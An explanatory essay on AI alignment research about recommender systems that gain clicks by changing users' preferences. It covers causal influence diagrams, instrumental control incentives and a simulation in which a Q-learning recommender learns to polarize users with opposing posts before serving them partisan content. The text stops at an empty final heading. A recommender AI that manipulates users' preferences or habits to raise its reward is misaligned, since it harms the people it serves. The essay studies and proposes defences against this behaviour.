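# Content recommendation and the incentive to change users' preferences without an environment reward

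## Recommender systems, rewards and preferences that change

A recommender system is software that selects a few items, such as films, songs, products, news articles or posts, to show a particular person from a very large collection. Netflix, YouTube and X all depend on such systems. Many are designed to increase engagement, meaning clicks, likes and time spent watching. But what people see can also change what they like, so a recommender rewarded for each click can increase its reward either by matching items more closely to the user's tastes or by shifting those tastes toward items that are easier to supply. Researchers in AI safety use this as a standard example of an objective that goes wrong, and some have proposed that the system should no longer be rewarded for what happens in the world after it acts. Whether this works depends largely on what replaces the reward.

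The example goes back to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he considers social media algorithms designed to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item shown. Russell thinks changing users' preferences "so that they become more predictable" works better than simply showing them things they like to click on, because the system can then show them items they are likely to click. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

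Russell's argument, as he puts it, has a gap. Predictability alone doesn't produce clicks, since a user who reliably ignores everything is perfectly predictable but never clicks. The system must also be able to serve the new tastes well. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) supplies the missing premise that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, either because more content exists for them or because strong preferences produce more engagement than weak ones. With that premise, the argument holds in principle, but evidence is needed to determine whether it describes any real platform. In the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, an early skeptic accepted the principle but suspected that, for the algorithms of the time, the gains would be too small to distinguish from noise.

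### From a user's history to a ranked list

*Towards Validating Long-Term User Feedbacks in Interactive Recommendation Systems* (2023) describes the basic loop. When a user arrives, the system builds a profile from the items the user has interacted with and the user's responses to them. It infers interests from the profile, shows an item, records the response, updates the profile and picks the next item, repeating this until the user leaves.

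X's "For You" feed is a convenient real case because the company released its code on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The feed gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from a global pool. A neural network then takes the user's engagement history and a batch of candidates, and returns a probability for each kind of response, as ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post* explains. X describes the final score as a weighted combination of those probabilities. The company, formerly Twitter, had earlier published a formula of the same type. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, that formula multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results, and the posts with the highest totals go on top.

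With made-up weights of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply, a post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. This score covers the response to one post and has no term for what the user will enjoy next month.

### The recommender as an agent

Other designs do take next month into account. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. To apply it, engineers describe recommendation as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choice in which the next situation depends on the current one and on the action taken. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, list its five parts:

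- A set of states, S. A state mostly records how recent recommendations fared. One design keeps a grid of click counts, with categories of content along one side and stretches of time (the last hour, the last six hours, the last day) along the other.
- A set of actions, A. An action is the item, or bundle of items, that the system shows.
- A transition function, T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
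- A reward function, R, which turns the outcome into a number, for instance 1 for a click and 0 for no click.
- A discount factor, γ, normally between 0 and 1, which fixes how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. Here, "agent" means only something that selects actions by this kind of standard.

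In *PrefRec* (2022), as in most of this literature, the recommender is the agent and the users are the environment. This setup is peculiar because changing the environment means changing people, which raises objections that a chess program's changes to a board do not.

The discount factor, γ, determines whether a system can increase its total reward by slowly changing the user. Suppose it must choose between two posts. The familiar one brings 0.4 expected clicks now and leaves the user's taste unchanged, so the next step also brings 0.4. The unfamiliar one brings only 0.1 now but shifts his taste so that the next step brings 0.75. The totals are 0.4 + 0.4γ and 0.1 + 0.75γ, so the unfamiliar post has the higher total once γ exceeds about 0.86. If the improvement lasts forever instead of for one step, the threshold drops to about 0.46. With γ at zero, the system compares 0.4 with 0.1 and always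 shows the familiar post. Such a system is myopic, meaning that its designers intend it to maximize only its immediate score.

Making a recommender myopic, so that it counts only immediate or near-term results, can reduce its incentive to change users' preferences, but it can also hide long-term harms. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) argues that a myopic learner has no incentive to change its users, because the change could only improve later performance. The paper also shows that myopia is harder to build than it sounds. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) argues that a short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps to carry out and removes the incentive for influence whose benefits arrive slowly, but also causes the system to ignore later harms. For example,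 clickbait gets the most clicks at a horizon of one step but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations afterward, which a system with a longer horizon would have reason to avoid. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Krueger and his coauthors ask whether changing the user helps the system score higher. Carroll and his coauthors ask whether every best-scoring policy changes the user, compared with a policy of doing nothing, even if the change is a by-product. With a horizon of one step, the change that clickbait causes in the user is a by-product, because the system gets its click whether or not the user later comes to dislike it.

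### Where the preferences sit

The states in such a model are records of behavior, which is an imperfect guide to a person's interests. *MBCAL* (2019) says the state should contain the user's interests, but it uses the interaction history instead because nobody can know those interests exactly. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both, but an article on federal politics will appeal more to Alice.

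To represent this, the model needs another variable, usually written θ, for the user's internal state. Carroll and colleagues (2024) include it in the transition function, which becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so showing an item now changes both the record and the user. They also let the reward depend on θ, so the same event can be worth different amounts to the user before and after the change.

A simplified model from the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues shows how a recommender can benefit from changing a user's preferences. The model describes an item by a list of features and a user by a list of weights on those features, and the item's value to the user is the sum of the products. If a user has a weight of 0.2 on politics and 0.6 on sport, a purely political post is worth 0.2 to her. If a few weeks of political posts raise her weight on politics to 0.7, the same post is worth 0.7. The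 recommender can benefit from this change without explicitly estimating the weights, because it only has to learn by trial and error that certain sequences of posts lead to more clicks.

Authors in this field are loose about what θ contains. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, and the 2024 paper combines preferences, beliefs and emotions into a single "cognitive state". In ordinary usage, a preference is what someone wants, an opinion is what she holds to be true or right, and behavior is what she does, including what she clicks. The looseness is mostly harmless for the argument about incentives, since a post can influence clicks through any of these inner states. It matters much more when someone tries to infer preferences from clicks. In the skeptical forum post's example, introducing a person to a new YouTube channel makes her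 later clicks on its follow-up videos easier to predict, though she may want exactly what she wanted before and have only learned where to find it.

### Drift and tampering

Preference drift is any change in users' preferences that the system causes, whatever the reason. Preference tampering is the narrower case in which the system changes preferences because doing so raises its own score. Drift is more or less unavoidable because, according to the 2022 paper, any recommender policy has some influence on what people like, even one that shows items at random. A random recommender cannot tamper, however, because its choices do not depend on any score.

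Telling the two apart in a trained system is harder. Kasirzadeh and Evans propose comparing the system with one trained the same way in an imaginary world where recommendations have no effect on later preferences. If the two policies would recommend different things in at least one state, the real system exploits what they call user tampering. The idea is sound, but the test seems to flag too many systems. If a myopic recommender's users grow fond of jazz after hearing a lot of it, then given a history full of jazz, it will recommend more jazz than its counterpart in the imaginary world, because it is responding to a taste that has already changed. The test would flag it even though it gained nothing by causing the change.

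A system with no incentive to change preferences also differs from one with an incentive to keep them fixed. Krueger and colleagues usually prefer the former, since people should be free to change their minds when they meet a good argument. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) make the same distinction in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They aim for an agent that does not influence preferences as a means to reward, though it may still change them as a side effect.

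### Taking away the environment reward

An environment reward is computed from what actually happens after the system acts, such as a click or a minute watched. Because these outcomes depend on the user, anything that changes the user can change the reward. There are three main proposals for removing this dependence.

To remove the recommender's incentive to change a user's preferences, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Agent Incentives* training a separate model of those preferences and rewarding the recommender for the clicks this model predicts. The predictions must be based on the user's original preferences. X's feed also ranks posts by predicted engagement, but its predictor uses the user's engagement history, so its predictions can change when her tastes and clicks do. A user model that engineers freeze before the recommender starts to act doesn't change with her.

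Another approach is to train the system only for accuracy, so that it is scored on how well it forecasts users' clicks and gets no bonus for the clicks themselves. If it trains on a fixed record of past clicks, it can't affect the data. But if its forecasts determine what people see, and their responses become new training data, it can improve its accuracy either by forecasting better or by making users easier to forecast. Russell's remark about predictability fits this system better than the one he was describing, because a user who ignores everything is useless to a system that maximizes clicks but ideal for one that only has to predict them.

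The remaining proposal rewards the system to the extent that the user gets what she wants. But what she wants may change over time, so the designer has to decide which preferences count. The 2024 paper compares using her initial, current and final preferences, among other options. It also classes ordinary click rewards as a case of using current preferences, since a click expresses what the user likes at that moment. A careless version of this proposal can therefore recreate the incentive to change users' preferences.

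In all three cases the system still has an objective, even without an environment reward. A recommender with nothing to maximize would have no reason to show one post rather than another. Everitt and colleagues note that under their own proposal, an agent rewarded for predicted clicks still has an incentive to raise them, which is why it keeps delivering content that people want. The question for each proposal is therefore whether the score that replaces the environment reward depends on preferences the system can change.

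### How to read a causal influence diagram

Everitt and his coauthors answer that kind of question with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of a decision problem. A square marks a decision, a diamond marks a utility (the thing the agent maximizes), and a circle marks any other variable. An arrow into a circle or a diamond means that one variable can causally influence another. An arrow into a square means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's start when it decides, and many authors draw this arrow as a dashed line.

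Their recommendation example, slightly simplified, has four nodes. A square on the left represents the posts to show, and a diamond on the right represents the clicks. Between them is a circle for the user's opinions after seeing the posts, and above that is another circle for her original opinions. One arrow goes from the posts to the clicks, because people click on what is in front of them, and another goes from the posts to the later opinions. The later opinions have an arrow to the clicks, and the original opinions have an arrow to the later ones. A dashed arrow goes from the original opinions to the posts, because the system knows something about the user before it chooses. The user's opinions need two circles because arrows never form a loop.

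In the diagram, two routes lead from the square (posts) to the diamond (clicks). The intended route runs directly from posts to clicks. The other passes through the later opinions, and a route of this kind permits an instrumental control incentive, which is an incentive to influence the opinions as a means to more clicks. The original opinions also affect the clicks, but no arrow leads to them from the posts, so the system can use them without being able to control them.

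Most of the graph's information is in its missing arrows, because each one rules out a direct effect, while an arrow only means that one is possible. The graph also contains no quantities, and Everitt and his coauthors acknowledge that it cannot show which of two incentives is stronger. The path through the user's later opinions shows that the system could gain by changing the user, but not how much.

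This diagram also contains only one decision, the choice of a whole series of posts. The user's opinions can shift partway through the series, before all the clicks have happened, so setting the discount factor to zero would not remove the route.

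## Why a recommender paid for clicks gains by changing its users

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) includes an early version of the diagram of posts, opinions and clicks. The diagram was drawn to model Russell's remark that reinforcement learning changes the state of the world to maximize reward, and that for a social media feed "the state of the world in this case is your brain". For instance, more emotional users may be easier to predict, and if so, the system could raise its click rate by making users more emotional.

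A recommender rewarded for real clicks has an incentive to change its users' opinions because the posts it shows affect those opinions, and the opinions affect its score. Carey and colleagues see little that designers can do about the first effect, so they propose removing the second by rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead.

### Defining the incentive

In older work on influence diagrams, an agent has an incentive to change a variable if it would benefit from being able to set it freely. By that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even though it can't. Carey and colleagues wanted a definition that covers only what the agent can bring about through its own decision.

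The analysis first gives every node in the diagram except the decision a function that computes its value from the nodes with arrows into it and a random term for whatever the diagram leaves out. A policy supplies the function for the decision. With all the functions in place, one can work out what would have happened if some variable had been different by fixing that variable and recomputing everything downstream of it.

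The 2020 paper calls its new concept a control incentive, and Everitt and colleagues later gave it the longer name, instrumental control incentive. The system has one on a variable X if, for every optimal policy π, there is some situation k that can actually occur and some alternative decision d for which

E[U(X(d)) | k] ≠ E[U | k]

The symbols have these meanings:

- E is the expected value, an average over everything random, when the system follows π.
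- k is what the system knows when it decides, such as the user's original opinions.
- U is the utility, here the number of clicks.
- d is a decision the system could have made, here some other selection of posts.
- X(d) is the value X would have had under d, here the opinions the user would have formed after seeing those other posts.
- U(X(d)) is the number of clicks if the system still showed the posts that π selects, but the user had the opinions that d would have given her. This is a nested counterfactual, because it places one hypothetical inside another.

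Suppose a recommender can fill a user's feed with either political or apolitical posts. Political posts leave her with a strong interest in politics, and apolitical posts leave her with a mild one. Political posts get 8 clicks from a strongly interested user and 5 from a mildly interested one, while apolitical posts get 6 from either. The best policy is to show political posts, which gets 8 clicks. If the user saw the same political posts but had the mild interest that apolitical posts would have left her with, the clicks would drop to 5, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on her interest in politics.

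In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the same test by imagining two copies of the decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable being tested, and the other affects it in every other way. In the example, that variable is the user's interest. Switching the first copy from political to apolitical, while leaving the second unchanged, reduces the system's clicks by 3.

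An incentive of this kind differs from an intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) ties intention to the reasons an agent chose its policy. Under one test, from Carey (2024) in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, an agent intends to influence a variable if its chosen policy would do no better than the alternative without its effect on that variable. In the example, political posts would bring only 5 clicks without the change in the user's interest, fewer than the 6 from apolitical posts, so the system meets the test. If apolitical posts brought only 4 clicks, the system would choose political posts even without that change. It would still have the incentive, since changing the user adds 3 clicks, but by this test it would not have the intention.

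### What the arrows can and cannot settle

Checking the definition directly requires all the functions, which nobody has for a real user, but the graphical criterion requires only the arrows. A diagram permits an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a path along the arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to a utility. The user's later opinions lie on such a path.

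The first half of the proof shows soundness. Suppose no such path exists. Then either the decision cannot affect the variable X, so X(d) equals X, or X cannot affect the utility, so replacing X with X(d) does not change the utility. Either way, the two expectations are equal whatever the functions are, so there is no incentive.

To prove completeness, Carey and colleagues assume that a path exists and construct a model with the same arrows in which the incentive is certain to appear. Every variable on the path copies the value of the one before it, and every variable off the path is 0. The decision is either 0 or 1 and the utility equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1. If the variable in question is instead given the value it would have had under a decision of 0, that 0 passes down the path and the utility falls from 1 to 0. A test based only on the arrows therefore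 cannot rule out the incentive when such a path exists.

But this second half relies on a single contrived model, so it does not prove that a real recommender with the same arrows has the incentive. If political posts in the example brought 8 clicks regardless of the user's interest, the incentive would vanish, though someone who didn't know the numbers would still have to draw the arrow. Carey notes that the criterion can rule incentives out but cannot establish them, and that nobody has yet worked out how often an incentive is present when the graph permits one. He suggests that a proof might be possible, similar to an existing result that variables connected in a certain way are almost always statistically dependent. Such a proof would still count incentives too small to matter.

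The answer also depends on what counts as the agent. Carey gives an example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, involving Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. Q-learning estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each state, then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole learner is the agent and reward is its utility, it has an incentive to influence the next state. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, its utility is the estimate itself, and its influence on the next state is a side effect. The system and any harm it does are the same in both diagrams, so a diagram that shows no incentive offers little reassurance if it leaves out the training that shaped the estimates.

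### The path through a user's preferences

Kasirzadeh and Evans apply these ideas to recommenders built with reinforcement learning. Their diagram shows each step of the Markov decision process, with a recommendation, a state and a reward. They add a separate circle at each step for the user's hidden preferences.

Some paths from recommendation to reward pass only through the states. These are harmless, since the system is just showing people posts that they click on. Others pass through the user's preferences. The shortest of these goes from a recommendation to the user's preferences at the next step, then to the following click record, and then to the reward for that click. The reward on these paths always arrives after the step in which the system made the recommendation, so a myopic recommender would ignore it.

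The definition of the incentive covers only a single decision, but this diagram has a decision at every step. Carey shows that the criterion can still rule out incentives if we analyze the decisions one at a time, treating the others as chance events.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the system can influence the user's preferences and can increase its expected reward by doing so. They note that a system may never learn to tamper even if it could. But they conclude that tampering is learnable in practically all leading recommenders of this type, and the diagram cannot establish that. It shows only that the system can influence users. For that influence to increase expected reward, some preferences must be easier to satisfy than others, as Russell's argument also assumed, and the system must be able to push people toward them without losing more reward than it gains.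 These are plausible assumptions about people, but they need evidence from outside the diagram.

### A simulated feed of political posts

To see whether a learning system would find such a strategy, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation. A recommender shows a user 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The user has a separate probability of clicking on posts from each source. The recommender never has access to these probabilities, and its state contains only six counts, the number of posts shown from each source and the number of clicks they received. Each click earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.999, so late clicks count almost as much as early ones. Each training session starts with one of five users, drawn at random.

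| Simulated user | Clicks on left-wing post | Clicks on centrist post | Clicks on right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The researchers wrote the rule that changes these numbers. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way, and centrists' chances never change. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped the chances at 0.75, a limit they call arbitrary, so that users would not end up clicking on everything. They took the idea from research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase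 polarization.

The system learned by Q-learning without a neural network, although large platforms that use Q-learning mostly use the "deep" version with one. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the simpler version because it provably converges toward the best policy, whereas a deep system might settle on a harmless policy even when tampering would pay more. (The proof assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, which isn't quite true here because the preferences are hidden.)

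They then ran the trained system for 10,000 sessions with each user. It showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, and their responses revealed which way they leaned. In the second quarter, it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, but they became more likely to click on left-wing posts afterward. In the second half, it showed them mostly left-wing posts and received more clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and gave the centrist user posts that matched his original tastes.

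The same phases appeared with four users the system had not encountered in training, including an extreme left-wing user with click chances of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05.

A rough calculation for the strong left user, assuming the random factor is always 1.1, shows why the strategy gains clicks. Thirty left-wing posts would bring 12 clicks if the system did nothing to change him. Showing him seven right-wing posts first would bring only 0.7 clicks, but it would raise his chance of clicking on a left-wing post from 0.4 to the limit of 0.75. The remaining 23 posts would then bring 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18.

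Much of the outcome therefore follows from the rule. If the factor averaged 1, the seven right-wing posts would be a pure loss. Showing these users opposing views works only because they recoil from them. If they had instead grown fonder of whatever they saw, the system would have had no reason to start with posts they disliked. The centrist's preferences didn't change because the rule exempts centrists, so this is not evidence that real moderates are safe.

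The system still had to learn its strategy, and it had only clicks to learn from. It learned to identify the user, change his preferences, and then get more clicks from him as a result. Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for tampering also works well here. The test can wrongly flag a system that only responds to tastes that have already changed, but this system shows the unpopular posts before the change. If preferences were fixed, the best policy would be to find each user's favorite source and stay with it. Once the system knows that a user leans left, a long run of right-wing posts has no use except to change his preferences.

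Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison with a simpler recommender is less convincing. This baseline picks sources at random for the first ten posts and then sticks with whichever has the best click rate. It collected a similar number of clicks, so they conclude that policies without tampering can do about as well. They find it worrying that the learning system still learned to tamper each time they retrained it. But about three of the ten random posts come from the opposing side, and under the rule these also polarize the user, as the researchers partly acknowledge. With a factor of 1.1, three such posts would raise the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts from 0.4 to about 0.53. So the baseline, though it does not tamper, probably gets some of its clicks from preference drift that it causes by accident.

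The simulated users also cannot leave, so they see all 30 posts, including the run they dislike. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), simulated users could quit. The recommender in that study was explicitly meant to polarize users, so its behavior is weak evidence of what a system would learn from clicks alone. It built up users' engagement before recommending extreme content, and it pushed their beliefs toward both ends of the spectrum. Even so, close to half of the centrist users left. If Kasirzadeh and Evans's users could also leave, showing them unpopular posts early in the session would lose the system more clicks.

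Kasirzadeh and Evans accept that their environment is highly abstract. They say it shows that a recommender can exploit user tampering but reveals less about how this would look in practice. They suggest testing deep Q-learning, longer sessions, a wider range of sources, and users whose preferences also shift for reasons other than the recommendations.

### When clicking becomes a habit

A recommender can also gain by changing a user without changing his opinions. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, model the user as a learner who values actions in two ways. A habitual system values actions that were rewarding in the past, and a goal-directed system plans ahead. The user's overall value for an action is β times its goal-directed value plus (1 − β) times its habitual value, so a user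 with a low β acts mostly out of habit.

At each step the user can pursue his well-being, wait, or choose an immediate reward such as social media. A short session can turn into a long one, and long sessions have unpleasant aftereffects. The model specifies all the rewards, so it also determines which behavior serves the user best in the long run. This makes it possible to tell when the user's habits conflict with his goals, which is much harder with a real person.

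The standard recommender in this model gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when they reject it. For each type of user, Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps and classified users' behavior in blocks of 200 steps. Users for whom most content was addictive usually ended up classified as "addicted," meaning they chose short-term rewards too often. Those for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform. Few users of either type settled into moderate use.

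The researchers then added a second module that gains points when users avoid content and loses points when sessions run long. This reduced addiction, but over time many users stopped using the platform. When both modules learned from every interaction, moderate use became more stable.

Livella and colleagues decide how rewarding the content is, so their finding that addictive content produces addicted users is close to an assumption. Their finding that similar users fared better under a different recommender is more informative. They acknowledge that their data are synthetic and their users simplified.

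The standard recommender is also a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that tracks how well each option has done recently and does not plan ahead. It gets more clicks because of the user's habit, but it does not build the habit for that purpose, so in the terms used here it causes drift rather than tampering. A recommender that did plan ahead could learn to build such habits deliberately, because they lead to more clicks later.

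### Why remedies for reward tampering do not carry over

Researchers had already proposed several designs to prevent reward tampering, in which an agent alters its own reward function to score higher for the same outcomes. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that a recommender that manipulates a user is instead tampering with the transition function. It changes the probability of a click without changing the reward function, since a click earns 1 both before and after the user changes. Manipulation resembles reward tampering because the user's response determines whether a recommendation earns a reward.

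The distinction matters because the designs assume that the agent cannot affect the reward function's correct parameters and can corrupt only its own estimate of them. In recommendation, the user's preferences correspond to the correct parameters, and recommendations change those preferences.

Most of the designs also require what Kasirzadeh and Evans call uninformativity, meaning that the hidden parameters have no effect on the next state. A recommender's next state includes the user's latest clicks, which depend on his preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that if designers left the clicks out, the system could not connect its recommendations with their results and would fail to learn.

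Whether to call this reward tampering depends partly on how the problem is described. Carroll and his coauthors, for example, let the reward depend on the user's preferences, which places some of the same influence inside the reward function. But this does not restore uninformativity, because clicks depend on preferences under either description.

One design does not need uninformativity. Applied to a recommender, it amounts to the proposal by Everitt and his coauthors to reward the system for predicted clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this more promising, but they see no settled way to keep the user model up to date. If a user becomes interested in politics on his own, a system that relies on his old preferences will keep showing him very little of it. If the model instead learns from his recent clicks, it will also learn any changes the recommender has caused in his preferences.

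## Replacing real clicks with predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues propose scoring the recommender with a user model that is deliberately left out of date. Engineers train the model on past clicks to predict how likely a given user is to click a given post, and they stop updating it before the recommender starts to act. The real user still sees the recommended posts, and her tastes may still change, but only the clicks that the frozen model predicts count toward the score.

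### The arrow that disappears

In the diagram of posts, opinions and clicks, one path from the posts to the clicks ran through the user's later opinions. Carey and colleagues redraw it with predicted clicks in the diamond and an extra circle for the model of the user's original opinions. An arrow runs from the original opinions to the model, and another from the model to the predicted clicks. A dashed arrow runs from the model to the posts, because the model is now the system's only source of information about the user. The posts still have arrows to the later opinions and to the predicted clicks. But the later opinions no longer have an arrow to the predicted clicks, so no path from the posts to the predicted clicks runs through them.

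No path now leads from the posts through the later opinions to the utility, so the graphical criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on those opinions.

In the earlier example of political and apolitical posts, a frozen model of a mildly interested user gives political posts a score of 5 and apolitical posts a score of 6, so the system shows apolitical posts. Showing her political posts would still change her preferences and lead her to click on them 8 times, but the system would get no extra reward for this change.

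The model has to stay frozen because the system could gain from changing it. The system can't do so while no arrow leads from the posts to the model, but retraining the model on the user's new clicks would let the posts influence it.

Farquhar and colleagues treat the frozen user model as a special case of their path-specific objectives. They describe it as computing the score while holding the user's preferences at their starting value. They consider this a rule of thumb, suitable when designers can record the starting value and expect the preferences to change relatively little.

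### Predicting for the original user

Freezing a model does not help if the model already contains the effect it was meant to leave out. Everitt and colleagues therefore also require the model to predict whether the original user would click on a post, without "baking in" the changes that earlier posts make to her opinions. They suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered that post individually.

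Carey and colleagues had earlier suggested two ways to achieve this. One is to use a model that assumes seeing one post has no effect on the response to the next. The other is to train the model on data in which each user saw only one post, so no earlier post could have changed the user before she responded. They also warn that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if some other variable acts as a proxy for the user's opinions.

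The diagram shows none of this. It has a single circle for the model and no information about how the engineers built it.

### Cats and pandas

An online discussion of the proposal includes a numerical example. A system suggests five posts in turn, with a link to the next one at the bottom of each. The user either clicks the link or leaves the site. She clicks a link to a cat post with probability 0.5. She clicks a link to a first panda post with probability 0.4, but if she does, she comes to like pandas and always clicks links to later panda posts.

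The user sees each cat post only if she clicked on all the earlier ones, so five cat posts bring 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125 expected clicks, or about 0.97. With five panda posts, she has a 0.4 chance of clicking on all of them and a 0.6 chance of leaving immediately, which makes 2.0 expected clicks. A system rewarded for real clicks therefore shows pandas, although she likes them less than cats when she arrives.

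A frozen model of the original user gives every panda post a probability of 0.4, including the later ones. The panda series then scores 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + 0.0256 + 0.01024, or about 0.66. Cat posts don't change her preferences, so the cat series still scores 0.97 and the system shows cats.

The frozen model makes the system short-sighted only about the user's opinions. The system still takes into account that she may leave, and would still put her favorite topic first if that kept her on the site. With real clicks as the reward, the advantage of changing her opinions grows with the length of the series. One cat post beats one panda post, 0.5 to 0.4, but two panda posts beat two cat posts, 0.8 to 0.75.

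This reduces the company's clicks by more than half, from 2.0 per user to 0.97. Few people would object if users grew fonder of pandas, but the arithmetic would be the same if they grew fonder of conspiracy theories.

### A model fitted to old logs

The system chose cats because its model gave every panda post a click probability of 0.4. The obvious source for that probability is the company's own logs. The original example doesn't include this step, but extending its arithmetic shows what can happen.

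Suppose the company has already shown the panda series to many users. Everyone saw the first panda post, and the 40% who clicked on it saw four more, so each series averaged 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6 showings and 2.0 clicks. If the engineers pool these records and compute one click rate for panda posts, they get 2.0 / 2.6, or about 0.77. The same calculation for cat posts gives 0.5, the correct rate.

They freeze this model and use it to score new recommendations. With a rate of 0.77 for each panda post, the panda series scores about 2.44, and the system picks pandas again.

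| How the system scores a series | Five cat posts | Five panda posts | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real clicks | 0.97 | 2.00 | Pandas |
| Frozen model of the original user | 0.97 | 0.66 | Cats |
| Frozen model fitted to pooled logs | 0.97 | 2.44 | Pandas |

The pooled model is also frozen, so nothing the current user does can affect her score. But its predictions reflect how panda posts changed earlier users, so the system chooses the posts that cause the same changes in her.

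The pooled model also treats posts as independent, since it gives every panda post the same rate regardless of what came before. So the independence assumption that Carey and colleagues suggest is not enough by itself, because a model can make that assumption and still get its rates from data in which posts affected one another. Their other suggestion, one post per user, does work here. Every user in the data would be seeing her first panda post, so the rate would be 0.4.

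Mixing in some clean data has a limited effect. The logs would need more than seven panda posts shown singly to new users for every panda series before the pooled click rate fell below the 0.5 of cat posts. With exactly seven, the logs would contain 4.8 clicks from 9.6 showings for every series, a rate of 0.5.

Routine quality checks could make matters worse. Engineers usually judge a click model by comparing its predictions with actual clicks. A panda series brings 2.0 clicks, so the pooled model is off by 0.44 and the frozen model of the original user is off by 1.34. The pooled model is better by that standard, and an engineer who didn't know why the frozen model was so far off would probably adjust it to match the actual clicks. But the frozen model has to be wrong about actual clicks, because it predicts the clicks of a user who hasn't changed.

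Statisticians call the error in the pooled rate confounding, where a third factor affects both the supposed cause and its effect. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the common practice of using logs to fit a model that predicts clicks from the recommended item and a feature of the user. This is sound if the logged system used only that feature to choose items. The predictions can be wrong if the system also used a feature that the new model leaves out. In the panda logs, the omitted feature is whether the user had already clicked on a panda post. An earlier click led the system to show the user more panda posts and also made the user more likely to click on them.

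This suggests a partial repair. The same paper points out that a recommender's operators know, in principle, all the information that led to a recommendation. If the logs record what each user had seen before, the engineers can fit separate click rates for first and later panda posts and use only the rate for first posts in the score. This is easy when a single click changes the user's preferences. It would be much harder if her tastes shifted slightly with each of a thousand posts and every user on the platform had already seen posts on every topic.

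### How users react as a node of its own

The pooled model and the model of the original user lead to opposite choices, yet they have the same causal influence diagram. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) uses this proposal as an example of how such diagrams can mislead. The paper adds mechanism nodes, which represent how a variable depends on its causes rather than the value it takes on one occasion.

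Their simplest example is a mouse that chooses between two squares, left and right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the chosen side with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The ordinary nodes are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism node, and these hold the mouse's decision rule, the chance of slipping and the usual location of the cheese, respectively.

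If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will start going left. An arrow therefore runs from the mechanism node for the cheese to the mechanism node for the choice. By contrast, carrying the mouse to the left square once would change its position on that occasion without changing any of the rules.

Kenton and colleagues use this kind of adaptation to define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

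The definition also gives a test for whether a system influences something in a goal-directed way or only by accident. The test is to change how the thing responds to the system's actions, let the system learn about the change, and check whether its policy is different. For a recommender, the "system" has to include the training, because a finished policy with fixed parameters won't adapt. A thermostat won't adapt either if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Similarly, a learning algorithm would have produced a different policy from different data.

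### The path the first diagram leaves out

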